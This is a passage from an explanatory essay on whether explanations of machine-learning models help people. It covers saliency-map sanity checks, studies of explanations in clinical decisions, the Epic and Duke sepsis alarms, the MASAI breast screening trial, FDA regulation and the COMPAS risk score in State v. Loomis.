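The basic version starts from the network's score for one label, say "pneumonia". For each pixel, the software calculates how much that score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The software calculates the gradients for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network's layers, then colours each pixel according to the size of its gradient.

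These maps tend to look noisy, so researchers have devised variations. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at certain points on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM measures gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined pixels into larger features, so it produces a coarser map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the map each time. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even after the researchers had randomised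 every layer.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network, which memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

A map that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness can look similar after the weights are randomised. For example, an image might have a black pixel with brightness 0 and a white pixel with brightness 1, and a model might score it as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so that the gradients are the weights. Trained weights of 5 and 2 give the map (0, 2), and random weights of −3 and −1.5 give (0, −1.5). The black pixel stays dark whatever its weight, and if the map ignores sign, the white pixel lights up both times. A white digit on a black background will therefore appear in the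 map of almost any network. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. After they randomised the weights, the signs in the map bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible.

Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, according to earlier theoretical work cited by Adebayo and colleagues. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it neatly outlines the lung, but it would do so even if the network had learned nothing about lungs.

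*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a picture with one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, so a method may fail the test as much because of the picture as because of its own flaws. A hospital considering a saliency tool would learn most by running the randomisation test on the kind of scan it uses.

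### Results from 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People given a model's predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain came from the predictions. In comparisons of a model with and without explanations, which had 7,706 participants, the explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. On a task like the beer reviews, where people's scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, that would be about half a point.

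Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies at high risk of bias but only 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in those at low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for highlighting influential inputs, 0.07 for showing similar cases, and −0.02 for describing what would have changed the output.

An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, from 2022, found no significant benefit. Haag's larger meta-analysis makes it unlikely that the earlier one missed a sizeable average benefit because its sample was small. Haag's is less informative about Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with interpretable models, since most of its studies used post-hoc explanations of black boxes. It also left out tasks such as pricing, in which people estimate a quantity.

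Nicolson and colleagues tested a model closer to the kind Rudin recommends for images. It estimated the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound scan with parts of its training images, and it showed users those comparisons as explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each judged 65 images in three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The difference between the last two stages was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

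The ten clinicians' results varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but neither age nor experience nor prior opinion of AI predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have identified these people in advance. Explanations also made the group slightly more confident.

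A larger imaging study had a similar result. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The improvement from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

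Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, which might help users who can't read a heat map. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people facts about a student or a worker and asked them to predict whether the student would pass a class or the worker earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw the model's reasons, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

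No style of reasons significantly changed people's accuracy. Neutral reasons made people follow the model significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came in cases where the model was wrong. About 30% of people who saw only predictions outperformed the model, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% of those who saw the two persuasive styles, though these differences could be due to chance.

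GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models, compared the texts, and expected similar results, but they did not test the new explanations on people. Better-written explanations could also make the problem worse, because a language model can write a fluent argument for an answer whether or not it is right. A much smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), included explanations from a language model and had 27 participants answer before and after seeing an explanation. When the model's prediction was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time both before and after.

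### What defenders of explanations reply

Lack of training may explain some of these results, since Bansal's participants were untrained and spent an average of only 13 minutes judging reviews. But explanations didn't clearly help the clinicians in Jabbour's trial or the neurosurgeons either, and they were working in their own fields. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which non-specialists benefited from explanations but specialists did not benefit significantly. Training people specifically to read explanations, as distinct from training them in medicine, may still help. The sonographers were estimating fetal age by eye, which is not how they normally do it. An operator who has worked with one system for a year might also learn from its explanations in ways that wouldn't appear in a single session.

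Another reply is that the explanations were poor. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this by reanalysing two earlier experiments to measure how much useful information each explanation added to what people already had. In one, on judging the sentiment of texts, the explanations added hardly any, so it is unsurprising that people barely improved. In the other, on detecting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Explanations can evidently help when they point to something people would otherwise miss.

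Better explanations do not always make people more accurate, and even explanations chosen by a person can make a wrong answer convincing. A member of Bansal and colleagues' team picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, but these did not significantly improve accuracy over the machine's highlights.

The best defence of explanations is that they have other users. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible, and that these differ between developers, clinicians and policymakers. Developers have used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's output, to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves relied on a readable model, because seeing its weight on bathrooms told them it would get a one-bedroom flat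 with three bathrooms wrong. They add that policymakers may demand a transparent model for judicial decisions, to be sure it doesn't rely on race.

Like the pneumonia case, this evidence supports giving a readable model to the people who build, check or approve it, but it doesn't show that the operator needs one.

### Designs that reduce over-reliance

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 1,000 people price all twelve flats before they saw any model. Each person then saw the model's predictions alongside their own estimates, which they could revise. This time, people who could see the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. Deciding first may have made them look properly at each flat, and it gave them their own starting figure. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to decide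 before or after seeing the model, and they changed other parts of the procedure too.

The same experiment measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.25, while someone who copies the model's prediction has a weight of 1. The weight was about the same whether people saw the simple visible model or the complex hidden one.

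The fourth experiment tested a warning, and this time the researchers assigned people at random. Half of the 800 participants saw a message saying that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people depart further from the model's inflated predictions. Seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting it when there was no warning, but the warning essentially removed that disadvantage. However, the researchers wrote the warnings for flats they had designed to be unusual. A hospital would need to recognise unusual patients automatically, perhaps with a second model, which would make its own mistakes.

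Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the model's second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with the model's doubtful answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because knowing that the model may be wrong doesn't tell a person which answer is right.

People advised by a model appear to be more accurate when its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people each received advice from one of five AI systems. Four of the systems were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores made this separation. The people they advised had average accuracies of 67%, 69%, 73% and 78%, in order from the worst separation to the best. An operator can use such a score without knowing how the model works.

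People also ignore good advice, so simply making operators more sceptical would be a mistake. In the final stage of Nicolson's study, clinicians wrongly disregarded the model about twice as often as they wrongly relied on it. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. But clinicians who copied the biased model in Jabbour's study would have done badly, and the explanations did not reliably reveal that it was flawed.

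## A sepsis alarm and a breast screening system: what outcome evidence can show

If explanations do not reliably reveal a model's flaws, an institution can measure its results instead. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm before independent researchers had properly tested it. Swedish researchers tested a breast screening system in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

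Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that recalculated each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score reached a threshold. The model was a form of logistic regression, a relatively interpretable kind of model, but Epic treated it as proprietary.

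Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers got 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that they set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range.

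| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It went off in 18% of hospital stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct.

On a ward that admits 1,000 such patients, about 66 will have sepsis. The alarm will go off for 181 patients, of whom 22 have sepsis, so nurses must check about eight patients to find one case. It will miss the other 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors will already be treating most of the 22. In the whole study, the alarm went off for only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 stays. Staff would have to respond to roughly 38 alerts to find one such patient.

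That is the burden if staff respond only to a patient's first alert. Nurses who get many false alarms also tend to stop looking at the alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

Singh traced the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well by that definition without giving doctors new information. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, not that it had made an error in its analysis.

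The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) describes how a second Michigan team examined the timing directly, using the scores of 77,000 patients. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score from a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for infection in the blood, it was 0.53, barely better than chance. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own concern that a patient had sepsis.

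Antibiotics were among those inputs, so the model, like the asthma rule, had learned from the effects of clinicians' decisions. A doctor who saw the list of inputs could have objected that an alarm meant to prompt antibiotics should not depend on whether someone has already given them. That was a good reason to let outsiders read the model. But the doctor could not have learned from the list how much of the model's accuracy depended on such inputs. The Michigan researchers measured that from patient records, without needing the formula.

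### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret than logistic regression. Each health system also trains it further on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had also changed other things, including the definition of sepsis and the local training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching to boosted trees.

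To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the new version caught 60% of cases in each:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerts that were right | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

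A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's higher threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before their blood count came back, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases before onset.

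The new version depended less on what doctors already suspected. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. But their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics at some point, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would have counted as not having sepsis.

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, ran the new version on every patient for more than five months before showing any clinician its scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the scores from 198,494 visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition the model was trained on, 0.94 for the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85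 for the one public health officials use for surveillance. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9% of alerts were correct, respectively.

Even the AUC of 0.89 somewhat overstates how well the model performs. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. It is easy to rank a person with a sprained ankle below a person with sepsis, and many such easy comparisons raise the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

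A hospital can use this kind of silent test to estimate how many alerts to expect without putting patients at risk. The test can't show whether anyone will benefit, because nobody acts on the scores. Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect on deaths either. Epic said that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

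### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who run it

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, and spent more than two years preparing for it. The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads measurements in the order they arrive. It learned from 42,000 hospital stays to estimate the chance that a patient would develop sepsis within four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

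A previous warning system at Duke had tired out staff without improving patients' outcomes, so the team decided who would receive the alerts before it wrote any code. It chose the rapid response nurses, who already travelled around the hospital to help patients in trouble. The nurse on duty carries a tablet that lists the patients in the emergency department and marks those at high risk. The nurse reviews each high-risk patient's record and phones the emergency doctor. The patient moves to a treatment list only if the doctor agrees. The nurse then uses that list to track whether staff have taken blood cultures and given antibiotics.

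The system ran silently for three months before its launch in November 2018. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold, and the team capped high-risk alerts at about four an hour, which it thought one nurse could handle. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers received weekly figures on alerts and treatment. In one early change, nurses began phoning the patient's bedside nurse, because messages through the nurse in charge of the department were not reaching the people who had to act.

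The clinical leaders knowingly gave up interpretability for accuracy. Sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them, so knowing why the network had flagged a patient would rarely have changed what the doctor did next.

The nurses did get a description of the system's limits. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes the one-page "Model Facts" label that Duke's team designed, modelled on the information that comes with food and drugs. The label gives the model's purpose, how it was validated, and when staff should and should not use it. For example, a nurse can learn from it that the developers did not train the model for intensive care, and disregard its score there. The label can have gaps, though, because its designers expected that a hospital might start using a model before anyone had validated it elsewhere, and fill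 in the validation section later.

Duke's network also used antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs because they improved its accuracy, so it raises the same doubt as Epic's first model. The 2020 paper reports no patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the nurses, the label and the phone calls made up for this. It does report that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

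### Why the TREWS study cannot prove that lives were saved

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm helps patients comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. It monitored patients at five hospitals for two years and raised 31,591 alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians recorded assessments of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed.

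The researchers then followed 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reviews the study, reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 5.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

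But clinicians decided which patients got a quick response, and their reasons may be related to who survives. Suppose 500 patients have typical sepsis and another 500 have a confusing illness, and that 10% of the first group and 20% of the second die however quickly clinicians respond. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the confusing ones.

| | Typical | Confusing | Deaths | Death rate |
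|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 | 13.3% |
| Slow or no confirmation | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 | 17.5% |

In this hypothetical hospital, a prompt response is associated with a death rate 4.2 percentage points lower, even though it saves nobody. Researchers can remove the difference by adjustment only if the records show which cases were confusing. They can adjust for age and laboratory results, but records seldom show that a patient looked well enough to wait or that the doctor was busy with a cardiac arrest.

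Even if prompt responses did save lives, the study could not show what would have happened without TREWS. It compared faster and slower responses to the alarm, and all the patients in the comparison had set it off. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is more than the design can support.

Comparing a hospital before and after it installs an alarm can also mislead. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts from Epic's first model. They warn that staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases. If a hospital with 100 cases and 20 deaths starts to diagnose another 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, its death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though no one's chance of survival has changed. Duke's team also planned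 a before-and-after study. It had considered randomising, but the few specially trained nurses would have carried their new habits over to the comparison patients.

Randomised evidence on these alarms is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found only three that measured real-world results. One of the three was a trial that randomised groups of patients at a hospital in Thailand. About 68% of sepsis patients in the groups with alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. An alarm can evidently speed up treatment, but whether that saves lives depends on how many patients benefit from earlier antibiotics and how many others receive antibiotics they didn't need.

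### A randomised trial of breast screening

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular breast X-rays (mammograms). Two radiologists normally read each one, but Sweden is short of radiologists. In the MASAI trial, researchers at Lund University tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual procedure or the software-guided one.

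In the new procedure, a neural network scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman on its own.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial they found 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, while the number of readings fell by 44%.

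Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman treated for one of these has surgery she did not need. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Many of these are aggressive. If the software had been sending mammograms showing dangerous cancers to a single reader who missed them, interval cancers should have increased.

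*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the procedure met this criterion.

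This type of result is called non-inferiority, and people easily read too much into it. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The trial supports the narrower claim that radiologists using AI can do 44% less reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

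Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figure needs some care. It is the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working backwards from the published figures gives

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% with the software, and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it.

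Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when larger, and finding those early probably helped. Others might never have caused harm, yet detecting one raises sensitivity as much as detecting a deadly cancer. Reassuringly, the gain held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Longer follow-up would help show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind, but only a much larger trial could measure the effect on deaths.

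Even so, this evidence is far stronger than the evidence for any of the sepsis systems. The researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without the software, so the two groups should have been similar in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. They also tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists reacted to the scores. If the marks on the image had made radiologists less careful elsewhere, the results would have included the harm.

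### The argument that tested results are enough

MASAI comes close to the kind of evidence that some philosophers and doctors think medicine should require of a learned system. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends this standard in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Shah, London points out that doctors use drugs they cannot fully explain, such as lithium, and argues that this is reasonable. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and patients have been harmed by treatments that had a convincing explanation but no benefit. If knowledge of causes is so unreliable, carefully testing results is a better safeguard. Requiring an interpretable model could mean accepting a less accurate one and exposing patients to more errors.

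London adds that people should use a system only for the task it was tested on. That condition would have ruled out using the pneumonia network to decide whom to send home, because its developers had tested it only on patients in hospital.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), which criticizes post-hoc explanations of individual patients' results. Like Rudin, they object that a heat map does not show what the network detected in the highlighted area. They add that doctors tend to assume it detected what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues would keep explanations for developers and auditors looking for faults, but to protect patients they recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals. The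 experiment two years later in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model fits their argument well.

The sepsis alarm also gives this side some support. Epic's first model was of a readable type but performed badly, and people discovered this by checking its scores against patients' records. By then, the model had already reached hundreds of hospitals. Testing the results protects patients only if someone does it before the hospital relies on the system and has the authority to act on the findings.

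### What a good trial leaves open

A trial tests one version of a product. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and the company has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers there was no real difference, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The new version looks at least as good, and a clinic could reasonably prefer it. But the trial tested only the old one, and an update that changes which scans score 10 also changes which women get a second reader.

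The saving also depends on where the software is used. Germany's programme also uses two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so a similar saving is possible there. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop, and an American clinic would be using the software for a purpose that MASAI did not test. Even among American hospitals running the same sepsis product, the thresholds varied.

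When people act on a model's output, they change the data that others will later use to judge it. Sendak and colleagues point out that an alert may lead staff to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis, so the success looks like a false alarm in the records. Alerts can also look more accurate than they are. Wong and colleagues note that an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can help a patient meet that definition. They found no rise in sepsis diagnoses after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small at their sites. A hospital that retrains a model on such records without correcting for these errors could make it worse.

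A good average can also hide harm to a group. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. But even in one of the largest trials of medical AI, a doubling of missed cancers among a tenth of the women would be difficult to detect. The whole comparison group had 93 interval cancers, so about nine would be in that tenth. If the software doubled the number to 18, the difference could still be due to chance.

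*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) found that a commercial score for predicting which patients would get worse performed unequally across demographic groups. Wong and colleagues looked for the same problem in Epic's new sepsis model and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from the groups' different rates of sepsis. Both studies used large numbers of ordinary hospital records, which can be better than a trial for checking small groups, though worse for establishing benefit.

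Most of these objections apply just as strongly to interpretable models, so they are mainly reasons for more testing. Interpretability can still help a reviewer decide what to test. For example, a reviewer who knows that a model uses antibiotic orders would know to check how it performs before anyone orders antibiotics.

### What the Food and Drug Administration asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, and the evidence it demands depends on the route to market. A company with a high-risk device must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies. Most machine-learning devices take the easier 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A test on stored images or records can be enough for 510(k) clearance, which does not require a trial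 like MASAI.

The FDA sets special controls for new types of moderate-risk device, which are binding conditions that later products of the same type must also meet. On 30 November 2026 it published two sets for software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One covers programs that predict how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that deliberately destroys tissue. The other covers programs that analyse pictures from a camera the patient swallows, and its controls address false positives and algorithm failures. The FDA made both classifications in December 2023, almost three years before it published the formal rules.

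The FDA has also authorised a sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which sorts patients into four levels of risk. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied the tool's development data. None of the patients at the lowest level died in hospital, compared with 18.2% at the highest. These figures are good evidence that the tool can separate patients by risk, but they don't show whether patients live longer when doctors use it.

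The FDA's main document on transparency is still a draft, proposed in January 2025. It covers the whole life of a device that uses AI, from design to monitoring after sale. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance would have developers describe how the model is built, validate it on representative groups of patients, deal with bias before release and watch for drift afterwards. The summary mentions no requirement that clinicians be able to follow the model's calculation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 finishing the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. Even the final version will be a recommendation, though companies that want a quick review have good reason to follow it.

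The FDA has made more progress on updates. A company can now include a predetermined change control plan in its application, setting out which changes it intends to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, though changes outside the plan may need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the agency's current guidance, which dates from August 2025. Such plans partly answer the objection that a trial covers only one version of a system. But the company does the testing, and a plan to maintain accuracy on stored mammograms does not guarantee that the number of interval cancers will stay the same.

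Some systems avoid these rules. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. American law thus already makes a kind of interpretability a condition of exemption from regulation. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. Duke's doctors can't follow the neural network's reasoning, but they can look at the patient's temperature, blood tests and history and reach their own judgment. It is debatable whether that counts as reviewing the basis for the network's score.

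Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. According to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, Gottlieb would neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts the society interviewed supported the plan. Sepsis Watch is such a model, and Duke extended it to two community hospitals within eight months of its launch.

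## Risk scores in criminal courts

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how to sentence people and whom to parole. Unlike a hospital and its patient, who usually want the same thing from a sepsis alarm, a prosecutor and a defendant usually want opposite things from a risk score. The defendant also has a legal right to contest the evidence. It therefore matters whether the defendant, as well as the judge, can examine the score.

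### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. An official fills in a 137-item questionnaire using the person's criminal record and an interview. The software weights some of the answers, adds them up and ranks the total against a reference group on a scale of 1 to 10, where 8 to 10 counts as high risk. Broward County in Florida has used the scores before trial, Wisconsin at sentencing and New York for parole.

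Northpointe's guide for practitioners listed the inputs to the COMPAS violence score, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but not their weights. COMPAS is a black box because the company treats the formula as a trade secret.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* records that he denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. It also included a caution that the scores should not be used to decide the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge mentioned the scores when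 refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that the court's use of his COMPAS score violated his right to due process. He said he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, because the formula was secret. He also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, while the score described how a group of similar people had behaved. He further objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

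In July 2016 all seven justices ruled against Loomis. They reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and the criminal record behind his score, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. They accepted the score's use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on his sex. The ruling is weakest on secrecy, because someone who can check only the inputs can find a mistake but can't show that it changed the score.

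The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS, or, in the words Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes, it approved the tool by "circumscribing its use". A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors
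- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- the developers built it to help corrections staff with matters such as treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

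The developer agreed with the last warning. According to *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, a post on a Wisconsin public defenders' blog, he said he had not designed COMPAS for that purpose.

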